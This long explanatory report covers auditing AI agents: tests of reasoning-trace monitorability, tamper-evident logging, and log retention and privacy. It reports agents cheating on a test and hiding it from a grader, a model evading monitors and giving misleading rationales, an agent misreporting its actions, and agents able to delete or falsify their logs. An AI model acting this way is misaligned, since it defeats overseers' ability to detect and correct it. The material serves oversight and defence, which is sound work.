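OpenAI tested Astra with a set of such evaluations, using another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as the monitor. In some, OpenAI changed Astra's environment, for instance by adding a hint, and the monitor had to determine whether the change had influenced the answer. In others, the monitor had to identify the steps Astra took on a problem with few valid solutions, or judge whether Astra had cheated on a coding task. The monitor saw only the reasoning, only the actions and outputs, or the whole run. OpenAI's score counts both the real cases a monitor catches and the clean cases it clears, so a monitor cannot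 do well by flagging everything.

Astra's traces scored lower than those of GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths. OpenAI attributes most of the gap to Astra's shorter traces, which omit or weaken the evidence a monitor needs and are more often empty or nearly empty. The gap mostly closed when Astra wrote longer traces.

In two of the tests, it didn't close. In one, on health questions, the planted change shifted Astra's answers, but its traces gave what looked like an independent rationale. This is the most worrying result for an investigator, because such a trace would be detailed, sensible and wrong about what influenced the answer. Astra's final answers to these questions acknowledged the influence more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did, so the output is worth reading as well as the reasoning. Wording can also mislead. In coding tasks where the model cheated, GPT-5.6 Sol described the workaround more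 explicitly as bypassing a constraint, while Astra often presented it as ordinary restructuring of code.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, states that Astra's monitorability "has decreased relative to GPT‑5.6 Sol". When told to evade monitoring, Astra sometimes succeeded, though OpenAI found no evidence that it could hide reasoning inside unrelated text. OpenAI stresses that its findings come largely from tests in which it told Astra to evade monitoring. That caveat is reasonable for evasion, but it shouldn't reassure anyone who relies on traces for audits, because the gaps described above appeared in tests without those instructions.

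OpenAI measured how often models follow instructions about the form of their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. In reasoning traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction about 61% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol about 16%, and GPT-5.5 Thinking less than 2%. If a model can shape its trace on request, the trace is weaker evidence, because part of its value was that the model seemed unable to edit it.

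Models can also do more without writing any reasoning. UK AISI tested Astra on competition mathematics problems with no written reasoning allowed. It estimated that Astra could solve problems of about 31 minutes' difficulty half the time, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, but cautioned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. It also found Astra's raw reasoning generally understandable but more compressed, with more phrases whose meaning was unclear. It made no claim about the model's overall monitorability.

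Future designs could make traces even less useful. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, which run the same layers of a network repeatedly and so allow more computation between written tokens. Several safety experts worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until humans could not follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability. OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes don't explain Astra's greater control over its traces, and is still investigating the cause.

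### Evidence that traces still help

Despite these results, monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better in OpenAI's tests than monitors limited to actions. Models also still write down thoughts that they might be expected to hide. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra stated in its reasoning that it was being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one high setting and 50.6% at the highest. An action log would show only that the model behaved well, while the reasoning trace would suggest that it may have done so because it thought it was being tested.

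The best evidence from a real incident comes from OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on how its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The agents had looked for the answers to a cybersecurity test instead of solving it, and some then tried to hide the cheating from the automated grader. According to the report, the models were "highly explicit" in their reasoning about these attempts.

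The report also shows how a trace can explain an action that would otherwise make little sense. In May, two months before the intrusion, an agent left a note on a server meant for software packages, asking for a missing file. Anyone who saw only the note might have suspected a human intruder or a software fault. The agent had reasoned that another agent, in a different environment, might have the file. OpenAI later reviewed the reasoning and outputs from millions of attempts in past training and evaluation runs, and found that cheating had increased over the training runs that contributed to the incident.

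This evidence has a selection problem, because a reviewer can easily find an attempt at deception that the model describes in its trace but may never find one that it leaves out. "Highly explicit" therefore describes the attempts OpenAI observed and reveals little about how many it missed. The agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, so the finding may not hold for Astra. OpenAI found little evidence that the agents tried to mislead human reviewers, and a model with that aim might write less in its traces. Finally, OpenAI could read the raw traces, while a customer investigating the same incident would have had summaries at best.

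OpenAI claims that its current system for monitoring reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach if it had been running. The claim is plausible, but the system also examines tool actions, so the claim doesn't show how much the reasoning traces would have contributed.

### Checking a trace against actions

A sensible rule is to treat a trace as evidence of what the model considered, and to check it against what the agent did. If the trace contains a plan to send refunds.csv and the mail tool's record shows the message, together they are strong evidence that the agent sent the file deliberately. If the mail tool has no record of the message, the agent may have dropped the plan, but the investigator should check the mail server's own records before concluding that nothing left the company. A message sent without a plan in the trace is still a leak, and the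 missing plan doesn't prove that it was an innocent mistake.

When a model's account of what it did conflicts with the record of its actions, investigators should rely on the record. Vispute and Kadam describe an agent that reported searching a cloud region in Montreal when its tool call went to Ashburn. An investigator can tell from the tool call that the report was wrong without knowing whether the agent was confused or dishonest.

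Their system looks for such conflicts automatically. Separate programs record the agent's calls to tool servers, its shell commands and its changes to files. After the run, a script compares these records with the agent's account to find actions the agent didn't report, reported actions that never took place, and inputs that don't match. The comparison produces a fidelity score between 0 and 1.

The script checks only the actions, so an agent could get a perfect score and still give false reasons for everything it did. In Maria's case, the rationale "Sending the refund file as requested" would pass, since the agent did send the file. The investigator would have to go back to the email to find out who requested it.

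## Protecting records against alteration and deletion

An investigator who compares the support agent's reasoning with the mail tool's record has to trust that nobody has changed either one. NIST's AU-9 requires organisations to protect audit records from alteration and deletion, but leaves the method to them. Cryptography can make a log tamper-evident, so a reviewer can detect later changes, but it doesn't prevent them or show that the log was complete or true to begin with.

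### Who might change the log

The attacker who planted the instruction in the customer's email might break into the retailer's servers and delete the email from the records. *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) describes a log designed to be kept on a machine that an attacker eventually takes over.

An employee might also have a motive to alter the log. The administrator who wrote mail policy 9, which let the agent send the file without approval, could change the policy number in the log to escape blame. The administrator's job may already provide the access needed to do this.

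The retailer itself might want to hide from a regulator how many customers were in the refund file. It owns the servers and the keys, so only evidence outside its control can expose a change to the log.

An agent that can run shell commands can delete a log file as easily as any other file. It could do so because of an injected instruction, or to conceal cheating, as some of OpenAI's agents tried to do in the Hugging Face incident.

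### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

People consult an audit log mostly when they suspect that something went wrong with the agent. If the agent can erase its own log, whatever caused a harmful action can also remove the evidence, and the remaining records may look normal. The agent's process should therefore be able to send new records but not change or delete old ones.

*Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) describes such an arrangement. Agents send events to an isolated logging environment, where they can neither read nor modify existing records. The retailer could do this with a log service on another machine, under an account that the agent's administrators don't control. Security engineers call this a separate trust domain, because someone who takes over one system doesn't automatically control the other.

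The software should send records off the agent's machine as soon as it writes them. If it uploads them hourly, an intruder has up to an hour to edit them. Schneier and Kelsey note that a machine with a reliable, fast connection to a trusted one can send each entry there, and that their more elaborate method is for machines without such a connection.

The log service should also use append-only storage, which accepts new records but doesn't let anyone change or delete existing ones. Schneier and Kelsey point out that no cryptographic method can prevent deletion. Preventing it takes write-once hardware or a paper printout, and they mention that Cliff Stoll once attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose. But append-only storage doesn't prove to an outsider that the records are intact. A customer whose data leaked would have only the retailer's word that nobody had temporarily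 switched the protection off.

### Hash chains

A hash chain lets a reviewer calculate whether records have changed. It uses a hash function, H, to compute each record's fingerprint, which is 32 bytes long with the common function SHA-256. Changing one letter of the data produces a different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same fingerprint. *NovaFabric (2026)*, which describes a system for sealing records of agent runs, traces the linking of hashes to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents.

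Each fingerprint in the chain covers the new record and the previous fingerprint:

h(i) = H(h(i−1) || r(i))

r(i) is the record at position i, the two bars mean "joined to", and h(0) is a fixed starting value. The table below shows the formula applied to three records from Maria's task, with invented four-character fingerprints. Somebody has changed "refunds.csv" in the second record to "summary.txt".

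| Record | Original text | Stored fingerprint | Fingerprint recomputed after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Software fetches message 8841 | 3f9a | 3f9a |
| 2 | Mail tool sends refunds.csv to the outside address | b21c | 77e0 |
| 3 | Model writes the summary for Maria | 5d48 | c906 |

A reviewer recomputes the chain of fingerprints from the start. The first fingerprint matches. The second comes out as 77e0, but the log has b21c, so somebody has changed the second record. If the attacker also replaces b21c with 77e0, the second record passes, but the third fingerprint then comes out as c906, which doesn't match the log.

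If the attacker also replaces the third fingerprint, everything matches, and a reviewer who has only the log will find nothing wrong. *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses (2026)* therefore treats a chain alone as protection only against local edits. The attacker could also delete the third record, and the first two would still form a valid chain.

A reviewer who has a trustworthy copy of the last fingerprint, 5d48, can detect both tricks, because a chain that matches it proves that the log still contains the same records in the same order. Without that copy, the reviewer can check only that the log is consistent with itself.

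Schneier and Kelsey make old records harder to forge by adding a secret key. The logging machine uses the key to compute an authentication code for each entry, then replaces the key with its hash and destroys the old one. An intruder who takes over at 10:03 finds the current key but can't work backwards to the key from 10:02. A separate trusted machine, which knows the first key, can recompute every later key and check the entries. The logging machine also registers the log with the trusted machine at the start and writes a closing record at the end, so deletion of the whole file or its last entries can be detected.

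This method protects entries written before the break-in. Schneier and Kelsey say that nothing protects later ones, because the attacker then controls what the machine writes. The method also doesn't protect against a retailer that controls both machines, since the retailer would have the first key and could forge everything after it.

### Merkle trees

Checking one record in a chain means recomputing every fingerprint between that record and the trusted one. This is slow for a log with a billion records, and it may require showing the reviewer other customers' data.

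A Merkle tree solves both problems. The software hashes each record, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats until one hash remains, the root. For a log of eight records, the proof that record 5 is included consists of three hashes: the hash of record 6, the combined hash of records 7 and 8, and the combined hash of records 1 to 4. The reviewer combines these with the hash of record 5 in the right order and checks that the result equals a root they already trust.

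*Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients (2019)* gives the length of the proof that a record is in the log as proportional to the base-2 logarithm of the number of records, so doubling the number of records adds only one hash. A billion records is about 2^30, so the proof needs about 30 hashes, or 960 bytes at 32 bytes each. A customer could check a record about their own refund without reading anyone else's.

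An inclusion proof shows that a record with exactly the given content is in the set from which the software computed the root. A consistency proof compares two roots from different times and, according to *Think Global, Act Local (2020)*, proves that the later tree came from the earlier one only by adding entries, so nobody deleted or changed the earlier ones.

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) presents tree-based logs for use with an untrusted logger. Auditors repeatedly require the logger to prove that old events are still present and that the current log is consistent with what they saw before. These audits are essential because a deletion can go undetected if nobody requests the proofs. The system handled more than 1,750 events and 8,000 audits per second.

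Certificate Transparency applies the same idea to the certificates that browsers use to confirm a website's identity. *Right to History (2026)* explains that public logs record the certificates, and that consistency proofs show that a log has not split into conflicting versions. Anyone can read the certificates and look for suspicious ones. An agent's log is usually confidential, so the retailer could publish the log's roots but not the emails behind them. Outsiders could then check the log for alteration but not for misconduct.

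### Signatures and outside copies

A digital signature proves that somebody with a particular private key signed that exact data, but not when they signed it or whether the content is true. The log service should hold the key, because an injected instruction could otherwise make the agent sign a false record. Even then, the retailer could rewrite the log and sign the new version with the same key.

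A trusted timestamp proves that data existed by a certain time. An outside service creates it by signing a hash of the data together with the current time. *NovaFabric* combines signatures and trusted timestamps for complete agent sessions.

The retailer can also give the latest hash or root to an outside party, such as an auditor, a timestamping service or a public transparency log. This step is known as anchoring. The outside party receives only 32 bytes, which reveal nothing about the emails. If the retailer's current log still produces the same hash, the records up to that point have not changed since the retailer handed it over.

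Anchoring leaves the newest records exposed. If the retailer hands over a hash every hour on the hour, somebody has until 11:00 to rewrite the records from 10:02. The hash also can't restore a lost log, although it proves that the log existed.

### What these protections cost

In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) combined a hash chain, Merkle trees over batches of 100 events, and anchoring on a public blockchain. They tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The hash chain alone revealed edits and deletions at nine positions but missed those at the last event, because no event followed it. The Merkle trees revealed those too. Only anchoring revealed a fork, in which an operator shows different versions of the log to different people.

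The full system took a median of about 48 microseconds and stored 512 bytes per event, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging. The paper describes the 48 microseconds as added time, but the increase over plain logging is only about 27. The slowest 1% of events took around 30 milliseconds because the software had to close a batch and sign it. These times exclude network time, and almost all the events were synthetic. A smaller test with 38 events from real coding-agent runs showed the same general pattern.

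Speed is not a good reason to leave out a hash chain. *AuditWeave (2026)* reports that its chained records took 93 times as long as adding an entry to a list in memory, but one processor core still handled about 44,600 events per second. The added delay would be negligible compared with the time an agent spends waiting for a model's reply.

Anchoring 100,000 events cost an estimated $2.30 on a network built on top of Ethereum, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend a blockchain only for parties in a dispute who never agreed on whom to trust. They consider a hash chain with write-once storage enough for internal audits, and a timestamping service or transparency log may be cheaper and simpler for companies that have already agreed on an auditor.

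Chained logs can also be compatible with legal duties to delete personal data. *aiAuthZ (2026)* describes a system that authorises agents' actions from a separate machine. Its chain covers a fingerprint of the sensitive content, so the operator can erase the content and still verify the chain.

### Omitted events and false records

All of these methods protect a record only from the point when the software writes it. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the coding assistant aider and made aider write false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. The chain verified in all 28 runs because nobody had changed the records after aider wrote them.

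Such gaps also occur without sabotage. SWE-agent, a widely used research agent for coding, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model requests several in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply, asks for a single call, and records neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found tool calls missing for this or a similar reason in 19 of 28 runs with one model. They also used a language model to read the source code of 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

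Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, prove that stronger cryptography can't reveal actions left out of a log. Suppose a company claims that a person approves every email its agent sends. In one case, the agent sends two approved emails. In another, it also sends an unapproved third email and leaves it out of the log. The logs, signatures, hash chains and anchored hashes are identical in both cases. A reviewer who has nothing else can never safely confirm the claim, because they must reach the same verdict whether it is true or false.

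The proof is simple, but it depends on the reviewer having no independent record of the third email, which is a good reason to keep one. Zhao and colleagues also assume that the company and its agent may leave out actions but never invent them. The experiment with aider shows that this assumption is too optimistic.

### Narrowing the gap

Sequence numbers can reveal missing records if the right component assigns them. *aiAuthZ* numbers every entry, and its verification software reports whether a break comes from a missing number, a wrong link or a changed entry. But if the agent's own scaffolding numbers only the records it writes, an omitted email leaves no gap. If a gateway numbers each tool request on arrival, a jump from request 3 to request 5 in the agent's log shows that request 4 is missing.

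A heartbeat is a record that the logging software writes at a fixed interval, such as every ten seconds, even when the agent is idle. If the heartbeats stop, the software or its connection has failed or somebody has switched it off. Heartbeats don't reveal selective omissions, because compromised software can keep sending them while dropping the record of one email. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest that somebody outside the company similarly watch whether the hashes used for anchoring arrive regularly, because an operator could delay one to gain time to rewrite records.

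A second record written by something the agent doesn't control is more useful than either measure. In an example Zhao and colleagues constructed, an agent's signed log contains three external emails with attachments, while the company's mail gateway shows four from the same account. The signature is valid, but either the log is incomplete or somebody else used the account. The gateway's record can't show which, because people share the account.

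Zhao and colleagues describe an email for which the agent's chat interface recorded a user's confirmation, but the server that issues permissions had no matching approval. If company policy requires that server's approval, the user's confirmation isn't enough. One such email disproves the claim that every email had the required approval, provided the server's log is complete. To confirm the claim, a reviewer would need evidence covering every email, such as the log of a gateway that no email can bypass.

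Dai and colleagues built a second record for coding agents and measured how well it worked. A proxy logged all traffic between the scaffolding and the model, while other software logged the processes the agent started and the files it changed. The scaffolding could not write to this outside log. A program then checked each of the two accounts against the other, much as Vispute and Kadam's script does.

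The comparison exposed all 28 of aider's false records. In a harder test, the researchers fixed their rules before running three agents with a new model. The program found 64 of 66 alterations and did not falsely report inventions or changes in any of the 84 untouched records. In an earlier test it found 109 of 115 alterations, but the rules set in advance also flagged 37 of 115 clean records. That number fell to 1 after the researchers read the records and added exceptions, so a company should expect to tune such rules for each product's log format.

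Careful reading is an unreliable way to detect altered records. Given only the records, Claude Sonnet 5 identified 49% of altered copies and wrongly flagged 5% of the originals. A majority vote of human readers identified 37% of altered copies.

A second record can also contain false information. In one experiment, modified scaffolding changed a failed software test result to a pass before it reached the model or the agent's record, so the log of model traffic also contained the false result. The operating system's log showed that the test program had ended with an error, which exposed the falsification in all 11 runs in which the test had failed. This supports capturing events at more than one point, though the operating system's log contained only the success or error code, not the program's full output.

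The method still relies on the company running the outside log not to alter it. Dai and colleagues checked their log against the model provider's stored copies of 708 calls, and all of them matched. A provider's copy is useful evidence because the deployer can't edit it, but it contains only what passed through the model. The coding tasks in the tests lasted seven minutes at most, so they provide little evidence about agents that run for days.

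### NIST's question about tamper-proof agent logs

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example security systems from commercial products, has asked for advice on this problem. Its draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), asks how to ensure that agents "log their actions and intent in a tamper-proof and verifiable manner" and how to tie an agent's actions to a human's authorisation so that nobody can later deny them.

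Parts of the question are unrealistic. Hash chains and signatures reveal changes but don't prevent them, and no outside record can verify an agent's account of its intent. The wording also makes the agent responsible for logging its own actions, which failed in the experiments with aider. A mail gateway or permissions server would be a better source for records of those actions.

Booth and colleagues list standards for the project, such as OAuth for granting permissions and MCP for connecting tools. Most of these concern identity and access, and none is for protecting logs. Booth and colleagues do propose linking each agent's actions to its own identity, which would help with the shared mail account in the example by Zhao and colleagues.

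The concept paper imposes no requirements. The public comment period closed on 2 April 2026, and NIST planned to use the comments to decide the project's scope and whether to build a demonstration. The intended final product is a practice guide with example implementations.

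## Storage, retention and privacy

A tamper-evident log can still be too expensive to search, and it can contain text that the company had a duty to delete. For AI agents, both problems come from keeping the full text of what the model read and wrote. Storing that text is cheap, but searching it costs far more. The privacy problems are harder because the passages an investigator needs are often the ones customers least want kept.

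### How much text an agent produces

An agent's software resends the whole conversation at every call. Suppose every turn adds k new tokens. The first call then contains k tokens, the second 2k, and the Nth N·k. A log that stores the complete input of every call holds

k + 2k + … + Nk = k·N(N+1)/2 tokens.

For example, if k = 2,000 and N = 100, the log of one run holds 10.1 million tokens, although the agent and its tools produced only 200,000 tokens of new text. At about 4 bytes a token, the complete inputs take up roughly 40 MB, while the new text alone would take up 0.8 MB.

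The gap widens as runs get longer. Doubling the run to 200 turns doubles the additions to 400,000 tokens but roughly quadruples the logged tokens to 40.2 million. A company that has logged a chatbot for years without trouble may therefore be surprised by the log volume when it applies the same settings to a coding agent that runs for hours.

These figures cover text only. A browser agent that saves a 500 KB screenshot at each of 100 steps adds 50 MB, and storing only what each step adds doesn't reduce that, because every screenshot is new.

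Some researchers would also like to keep a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing each token. For a model with 80 layers, each producing 8,192 numbers of 2 bytes, one token's activations take up about 1.3 MB (80 × 8,192 × 2 bytes), more than the text of the entire 100-turn run. Activations for all 200,000 tokens would take up about 262 GB. Anyone with the exact model and input can recompute them later, apart from small numerical differences, so a provider can keep the tokens and a copy of that version of the model instead. A deployer that uses a closed model has no access to the activations and can't recompute them.

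### What storage costs

Suppose a company's agents make 10,000 of these 100-turn runs a day. Assume that archive storage costs $1 per terabyte per month, and that a security-log platform charges $3 per gigabyte it takes in. The platform indexes records so that analysts can search them in seconds and set up alerts. Both prices are illustrative round figures, and a buyer should replace them with real quotes.

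| What the log keeps | Volume per year | Searchable platform | Archive, keeping each record for 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete input of every call | 146 TB | $438,000 | $1,752 |
| Additions only | 2.9 TB | $8,760 | $35 |
| Activations | 957,000 TB | $2.9 billion | $11.5 million |

Under these assumptions, the searchable platform costs 250 times as much as the archive, and prices would have to be very different to reverse that order. Cost is therefore usually a poor reason not to keep transcripts, though it may be a good reason not to index every word of them. Activations are the exception, because even archiving them would be expensive.

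The archive is cheap partly because retrieving a file can take hours and nobody can search the text until it has been retrieved. The retailer therefore needs a small searchable index that gives the location of each run. Without one, it may have to retrieve a month of files to find Maria's task when a customer reports a leak.

The New York Times and other news organisations are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and want to search ChatGPT's logs for copies of their articles. In a motion for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs (2026) say that OpenAI keeps conversations in searchable tables for 30 days, then deletes them or compresses them for long-term storage. They allege that OpenAI made tens of billions of conversations unsearchable by compressing them after the lawsuit began.

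OpenAI's designated witness declared in 2025 that searching the logs for particular text would require a custom system, and that he knew of no earlier effort that had retrieved individual conversations from the company's main offline store. The plaintiffs call these statements false, saying OpenAI had already built tools to search large sets of conversations. *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (Moreno, 2026) reports that OpenAI denies misrepresenting its abilities. A company can avoid this kind of dispute by retrieving one old run from its archive every few months and timing how long it takes.

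### What each saving gives up

**Deduplication** means storing each piece of text once. The record of a model call then lists references to the system prompt, messages and tool results in the order the model received them. In the example, this reduces storage from 40 MB to slightly more than 0.8 MB, and an investigator can still rebuild every input exactly.

Storing only what each call adds to the previous one works only if the software records what it actually sent. Many agents shorten or summarise old messages when the context window fills up. If the log assumes that each call contained everything before it, an investigator might conclude that a hidden instruction from turn 3 was still in the model's input at turn 60, when the software had dropped it at turn 40. Storing a hash of the complete input with each call lets the investigator check the input they rebuild from the log.

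**Storage tiers** slow access to older records. A company might keep 30 days of full text on a searchable platform and move older text to an archive. An investigator can still reconstruct an incident from five months ago but may spend the first day waiting for files. Alert rules also stop covering archived text, so checking it for a newly discovered attack pattern requires a separate search.

**Sampling** saves money by keeping only some runs. It works well for estimating averages, such as how often the agent fails to find an order, but poorly for investigating one particular leak. If the company keeps 1% of runs, it has a 1% chance of having the run it needs. The probability that a sample keeping a share p of runs contains none of m affected runs is (1 − p)^m. Even if an attack succeeds 50 times, a company that keeps 1% of runs has about a 60% chance of having kept none of the affected runs.

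Samples can also change after they are drawn. OpenAI and the news organisations agreed on a sample of 20 million conversations, but the News Plaintiffs say that OpenAI replaced more than a million because the originals had since been deleted, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. They argue that the replacements left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had looked up material online. This is one side's account, but the mechanism is plausible, because conversations that users delete probably differ from those they keep, so a sample drawn only from the kept ones isn't random.

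**Keeping full content only for flagged runs** greatly reduces the amount of text a company stores. If a monitor flags 1% of runs, the company keeps metadata for all of them and full text for only that 1%. But the company most needs the text of the runs the monitor misses, because it collected no other evidence at the time. The monitor might well have passed Maria's task, as the filter did.

A short buffer makes this saving much safer. The retailer keeps the full text of every run for, say, 90 days and then deletes the text of unflagged runs. With deduplication, 10,000 runs a day would fill only 720 GB in that time. The retailer can fully investigate any complaint that arrives within the 90 days, but after that it has only metadata for unflagged runs. If that metadata includes the recipient of each email and the hash of each attachment, which take up little space, the retailer can still tell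 which file went where.

### Why the records are sensitive

Conventional security logs contain some personal data, such as account names and network addresses. An AI log that records full text may contain almost anything, including users' questions about their illnesses, debts and marriages. People also tend to explain themselves over several messages, so a whole conversation reveals more than any single message. OpenAI made this argument in the copyright case when it distinguished complete conversations from the single prompts and outputs involved in a lawsuit against Anthropic. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* quotes OpenAI's comparison with overhearing an entire conversation instead of a five-second fragment.

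When an AI system is an agent, its logs can also contain data about people who never used it. The customer with the late sofa emailed a furniture shop, probably without knowing that an AI agent would read the message, and a full log now contains a copy. If the agent had opened refunds.csv to check its contents, the log would also include the bank details of everyone waiting for a refund.

Logs can also expose credentials. Once the coding agent in the attack described by Chen and colleagues has read the developer's cloud credentials, they are in its context window, and a log of complete inputs stores them again at every later call. Even if the company stops the attack from sending anything out, its log may still contain working keys that every analyst with access can read.

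Copying text into a log also removes the protection it had at its source. The personnel department may restrict a salary file to three people, but if one of them asks an agent to summarise it, the file's contents end up in a log that twenty engineers use for debugging. The log is an attractive target because it gathers material like this from every system the agents can reach. An intruder who gets into it can read material from the mail server, the document store and the customer database without breaking into each one.

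Carelessness has already exposed AI logs to the public. In January 2025, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz found a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It contained more than a million log entries, including users' chat histories and secret keys. DeepSeek closed the database after Wiz reported it. The researchers' access doesn't prove that criminals also found the database, but encrypting data in transit and requiring strong user passwords would not have kept them out.

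### The New York Times orders

Courts can also take control of chat logs, as the copyright case brought by news organisations against OpenAI shows. In January 2025, the news organisations complained that OpenAI was deleting evidence. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang declined to make the company preserve everything, but she asked whether it could separate the chats that users wanted deleted, or anonymise them. OpenAI objected that users had asked for these deletions and that privacy laws around the world provided for them.

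Four months later, Judge Wang had still not heard whether OpenAI would set these chats aside. Her *Order* (2025), issued on 13 May, required the company to preserve all output log data it would otherwise delete from then on, even where a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law might require it.

OpenAI normally removes deleted chats within 30 days. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), a court order suspended these deletions for users of ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and for most business customers using its API. The order didn't affect ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu, or customers with a zero-retention agreement, under which OpenAI doesn't store prompts or answers. OpenAI put the preserved data in a separate system that only a small, audited legal and security team could access.

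OpenAI's duty to preserve new data lasted about four and a half months. The parties agreed to end it from 26 September in the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations* (2025). OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also agreed to preserve future logs from accounts linked to web domains that the news organisations had listed.

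That last arrangement is much narrower than the original order. OpenAI had told the court in January 2025 that it had no existing way to preserve only the conversations that referred to the plaintiffs' articles, a claim the plaintiffs dispute. The case suggests that a company that can't pick out the relevant records can offer a judge little except keeping everything or losing evidence. Recording the account, region and date of each run in an index takes few resources, and it would let a company propose a narrower hold at the start of a case.

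The parties also disputed which logs OpenAI had to hand over. The news organisations asked for 120 million conversations but accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. The sample came from consumer chats between December 2022 and November 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). In October 2025, OpenAI proposed to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work, but Judge Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million.

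OpenAI (2025) argued on appeal that disclosure on this scale broke the rule that evidence-gathering must be proportionate. District Judge Sidney Stein disagreed on 5 January 2026. According to Lee (2026) in *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*, the judge accepted that users had sincere privacy interests but found three safeguards sufficient: the reduction to 20 million conversations, the removal of identifying information, and a protective order restricting who could see the material. Conversations without news articles were still relevant because they could show whether ChatGPT competes with newspapers.

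The reasoning is sound for a copyright case, but it should worry anyone who assumes that seemingly irrelevant chats will stay private. Even a conversation with ChatGPT about a rash, which has nothing to do with journalism, could be relevant as an example of ordinary use.

In March 2026, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The news organisations asked for sanctions on 9 July, alleging that OpenAI had continued to delete logs after the May 2025 order. OpenAI's spokesperson called the allegations "blatantly false" in the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI faces sanctions bid* (2026). In August, the company denied that it had violated the order.

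On 2 November 2026, the parties were still waiting for a ruling on the main copyright question, according to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*. OpenAI's timeline, *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, has entries up to 30 October and lists no decision on sanctions, but it may omit things because OpenAI is a defendant.

Protective orders kept the copyright sample from the public, but another court has since refused to keep most of one user's chats secret. The user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, and the province and others are suing OpenAI for not alerting the police. Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) reports that on 3 December a federal judge in California allowed OpenAI to hide only practical instructions for making weapons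 and one name from the conversations in the court filings. The public interest in that case is unusually strong, but OpenAI also argued from US communications law and Canadian privacy law, and the judge rejected both arguments.

### Duties to keep and duties to delete

A company can be required to both keep and delete the same record. The EU AI Act will require logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, and some industries already require longer. PCI DSS, the security standard for payment cards, requires a year of audit logs for systems that handle card data, with the last three months immediately available. It also forbids keeping a card's three-digit security code after the payment has been authorised, even in encrypted form. If a customer types that code into a chat with the refunds agent, the retailer has to keep the log without the code. The only good way to do this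 is to remove the code before writing the record.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), by contrast, limits personal data to what is necessary for a stated purpose, a principle called data minimisation. Its storage limitation principle allows a company to keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as that purpose requires. The GDPR sets no specific retention period for logs, so the company has to choose one and be able to defend it.

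Security is a legitimate purpose, so a retailer can probably justify keeping transcripts for the period in which customers tend to report problems. The possibility that they might be useful one day would be a weak justification for keeping them for ten years. People can also ask a company to erase their data, though there are exceptions, such as for data needed in legal claims.

A foreign court order makes this harder, because the GDPR accepts a legal obligation as a reason to process personal data only if the obligation comes from EU or member-state law. An American order wouldn't qualify by itself, so a company in OpenAI's position would probably have to rely on another ground, such as its interest in defending itself. When asked whether the hold violated the GDPR, OpenAI said publicly only that it had to follow the law and was challenging the order. The later exemption for European data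 removed much of the conflict, but OpenAI had already spent months keeping chats that European users had deleted.

NIST's control enhancement AU-3(3) limits the personal information in audit records to the elements that the organisation has identified in a privacy risk assessment. This is easy to apply to a login record with fixed fields but hard to apply to free text, because nobody can list in advance what a customer will put in an email. An organisation could satisfy the wording by naming "text of the model's input" as one element, but the log could then contain almost any personal information. A better way to apply the control is to keep the fixed fields in the ordinary log and put the full text in a separate store with fewer readers and a shorter retention period.

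Under a zero-retention contract, the provider keeps no copy of the customer's inputs and outputs. That protects customers if somebody breaks into the provider or a court orders it to preserve its logs, as the OpenAI case showed. But the provider then can't help with an investigation. Dai and colleagues used a provider's stored copies to check their own log of model calls, which a deployer with zero retention couldn't do. Even without such a contract, OpenAI normally removes business customers' inputs and outputs from its logs after 30 days, so a deployer that discovers a leak 40 days later would have only its own records.

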